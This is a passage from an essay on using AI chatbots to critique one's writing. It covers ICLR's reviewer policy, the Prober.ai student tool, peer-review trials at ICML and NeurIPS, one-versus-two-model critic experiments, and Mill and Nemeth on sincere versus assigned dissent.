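ICLR applies the principle to reviewers. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model to write or edit a review to submit their original, unaided assessment and their exchanges with the model. An author could do something similar in private. The nurse could write down her conclusion, her main reason and how sure she is before asking for criticism. Comparing that note with her final column would show her whether her opinion had changed, which people in the autocomplete experiments mostly failed to notice. She shouldn't copy ICLR's penalty, though, because treating a substantial mismatch between the first assessment and the final review as misrepresentation, as ICLR does, could discourage a reviewer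 from changing their mind for a good reason.

### Questions the author has to answer

Most tools let an author ignore a question, but Prober.ai, a writing tool for students that runs on GPT-5.6, withholds its advice until the student has replied (Bi, Wei and Zhou, *Prober.ai*, 2026). The student can choose between two critics. "Reviewer #2" asks four questions, about the essay's main claim, its reasoning, the opposing case and how far the conclusion extends. "Confused Reader" asks two, about places where an outsider would get lost. The instructions forbid the model to rewrite the essay or call any part of it weak. If the student's written defence in reply to a question is good enough, the tool gives a suggestion of under 130 words, which can't be a paragraph ready to paste in.

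Software first checks that the defence has at least 18 words, a word such as "because" that signals reasoning, and some words in common with the question. The model then judges whether the defence addresses the point. If it fails, the student gets a hint about what is missing. After two hints, a genuine attempt of ten words is enough.

Rules like these reject "idk", but they also reject good answers for being too short. For example, they would also reject this reply from the nurse: "Slow buses can't be the reason, because patients on the express route miss appointments too."

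Prober.ai satisfies the third condition better than it might seem to, because a student has to answer its questions only if she wants further help. If she thinks a question is silly, she can leave it unanswered and keep her sentence. A less obvious risk is that defending her draft will harden her opinion. She could come to believe what she has just written, as may happen with autocomplete, and here she has written a justification of the draft before hearing any advice on changing it. The fixed list of questions could also give every essay a paragraph on the opposing case and another on scope, whether or not it needs them.

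Bi and colleagues tried the tool on sample essays and report that its questions addressed real weaknesses and that the check separated thin defences from substantial ones. They have not run a controlled study with students, but they plan to compare versions with and without the required defence, and the software can record all the data they would need. For now, the case for making authors answer rests on reasoning and older research on people. Bi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Latifi and colleagues, who found that questions from fellow students improved argumentative writing more than ordinary feedback did.

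### Trials with peer reviewers

Conferences have begun testing restrictions on AI help in trials with thousands of reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that scores at ICML were nearly the same whether reviewers were allowed limited use of LLMs or banned from using them, even when comparing reviews of the same paper.

The trial can't show what any one form of help does, or whether limited help leaves a reviewer's judgement alone, because it compared two mixtures of permitted and forbidden use. Of the surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5 percent reported at least one use that it prohibited, such as asking a model to identify a paper's weaknesses. A detector classed 48 percent of the reviews written under the ban as human, compared with 35 percent under the permissive policy. The trial does show how hard it is to hold people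 to a form of help, and an author working at home has to rely on her own resolve to keep to one.

In its 2026 experiment comparing forms of help, NeurIPS planned to assign volunteer reviewers at random, paper by paper, to work unassisted, use a model with minimal guidance, or use one with more structured guidance. Senior committee members assess the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading, and the conference logs every exchange with the model. No results had appeared by early December 2026. High marks for the structured version wouldn't show whether it also leads reviewers to make the same points, but researchers could check this in the reviews and logs.

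### One critic or two

An author who distrusts a single AI critic can consult a second. In Kumar and colleagues' writing experiment, using one assistant made people's ideas slightly more alike. Another group got short comments from both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as they wrote. For the argumentative essay, one model commented on counterarguments and persuasiveness and the other on logic and evidence, with the roles assigned at random. For the creative essay, one commented on imagination and the other on craft.

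| Group | Similarity of ideas | Gain in essay quality over no AI (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.735 | – |
| One model | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two models | 0.737 | 0.23 |

Both kinds of help clearly improved the essays, and the difference in quality between them could be due to chance. For two models, the similarity of the essays was statistically indistinguishable from that of essays written without AI.

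These effects are small and uncertain. One model raised similarity by 0.013, or less than 2 percent, and it is unclear how many lost arguments that represents, if any. The p-value was 0.033, below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the threshold of about 0.017 that a standard correction for three comparisons would require. The difference between one model and two had a p-value of 0.065, so the evidence that the second model helped is even weaker. Only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable essays, leaving an average of about 27 essays per question in each group. The similarity figures also combine argumentative and creative essays.

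Even if the benefit is real, the second model may not have caused it. People in that group had a model from a second company, a division of roles and an extra participant in the conversation, all at once. Kumar and colleagues would have needed two more groups to separate these effects, one with a single model playing both roles and one with two models giving the same general feedback.

There is some reason to think the roles matter more than using different models. Models from different companies share many of their errors, and AI reviews of the same paper resemble one another more than human reviews do. Baumann and colleagues found that this gap became larger, relative to the ordinary variation between papers, when they compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions. A second model given the same request will probably repeat much of the first one's critique, though it will add something.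 If the roles matter more, the nurse could ask one chatbot to read her column as a taxpayer and then as a bus driver.

Using more critics also creates more work. People who used two models were more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused than people who used one, and they found the help less useful. The researchers had assigned ChatGPT to suggest counterarguments, and one participant complained that it "just kept suggesting counterarguments".

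### Different objections for different authors

If every columnist consults the same two critics, they may all still receive the same objections. Suppose there are 20 sound objections to free buses, and a chatbot gives ten columnists the same five. The other 15 may never appear in the newspaper. If the chatbot instead chose five at random for each columnist, each objection would have a 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent, chance of reaching none of them, so on average about 19 of the 20 would reach at least one columnist.

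With random selection, each columnist would receive the most serious objection only a quarter of the time. A compromise is to give everyone the two most serious objections and choose the other three at random. The ten columnists would still receive about 17 of the 20 objections between them.

Developers could get this variety by sampling from a longer list or by training models to produce more diverse criticism. *Argument Collapse* found that asking models for diversity widened the range of their essays, but nobody in that study received criticism. The proposal to vary objections between authors rests on arithmetic and on the assumption that a model can tell sound objections from filler. It would also work badly for factual errors, which every author needs to hear about.

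### Assigned objectors and sincere opponents

A chatbot will argue against free buses if a nurse who supports them tells it to, but it has no stake in whether she wins. John Stuart Mill thought an opponent's sincerity mattered. He wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that it isn't enough to hear opposing arguments from one's own teachers, who present them along with refutations. A person must hear them "from persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost to defend them, or she won't feel how strong they are.

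Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument is on one side. By that standard, the nurse needs a sincere opponent to tell her why someone might reasonably want passengers to pay, but not to tell her that she has used the wrong year's figures. Where an important truth has no opponents left, Mill thought it indispensable to imagine them and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. He also wished that teachers would devise a way to make the difficulties of a question as vivid as a real opponent would. A chatbot told to object is such a device. But Mill recommended this substitute for questions that nobody disputes any more, and many people still oppose free buses.

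The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a dissenter's sincerity affects how others think. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In some groups a third person argued for a high one, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted the same arguments for both versions. Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for their initial view, while the sincere dissenter prompted more original thought.

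Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. They varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion, which could match the assigned position, contradict it or remain unknown. A sincere dissenter was more effective than all three kinds of devil's advocate, even the one who truly held the assigned position, so assigning the role seems to weaken the effect of dissent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

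A well-made objection is equally strong whoever raises it. If free buses would attract so many passengers that the city had to buy more vehicles, the city would face that cost whether a taxpayer or a chatbot pointed it out. Nemeth's results don't contradict this, because her dissenters' arguments were identical and only the listeners' thinking changed. An author who knows she tends to dismiss assigned objections could make herself answer each one as if an angry reader had sent it.

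Experiments suggest that people who think they are talking to an AI argue back less and change their minds more, as Tomaino described. A chatbot's objection may therefore change the nurse's mind without making her think as hard as a sincere opponent would. Nemeth's participants were also in groups where most people agreed with them, and a dissenter helps partly by breaking that unanimity. The nurse works alone, so her experience might differ. No trial has compared a model told to object with a sincere human opponent by grading the arguments authors revised in response.

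The reply about force holds for objections that somebody has already stated. But sincere opponents also choose which objections to state, and the bus driver who worried about the last bus would base that choice on experience.

Opponents can also judge her answer. Mill asked how anyone could know that an answer is satisfactory if the objectors have no chance to show that it isn't. Suppose the chatbot objects that taxpayers will resent paying for buses they never use, and the nurse adds a sentence about shorter queues at the hospital. The chatbot may accept that. If she shows the revised paragraph to a neighbour who drives everywhere and resents the tax, she will find out whether it answers his objection.
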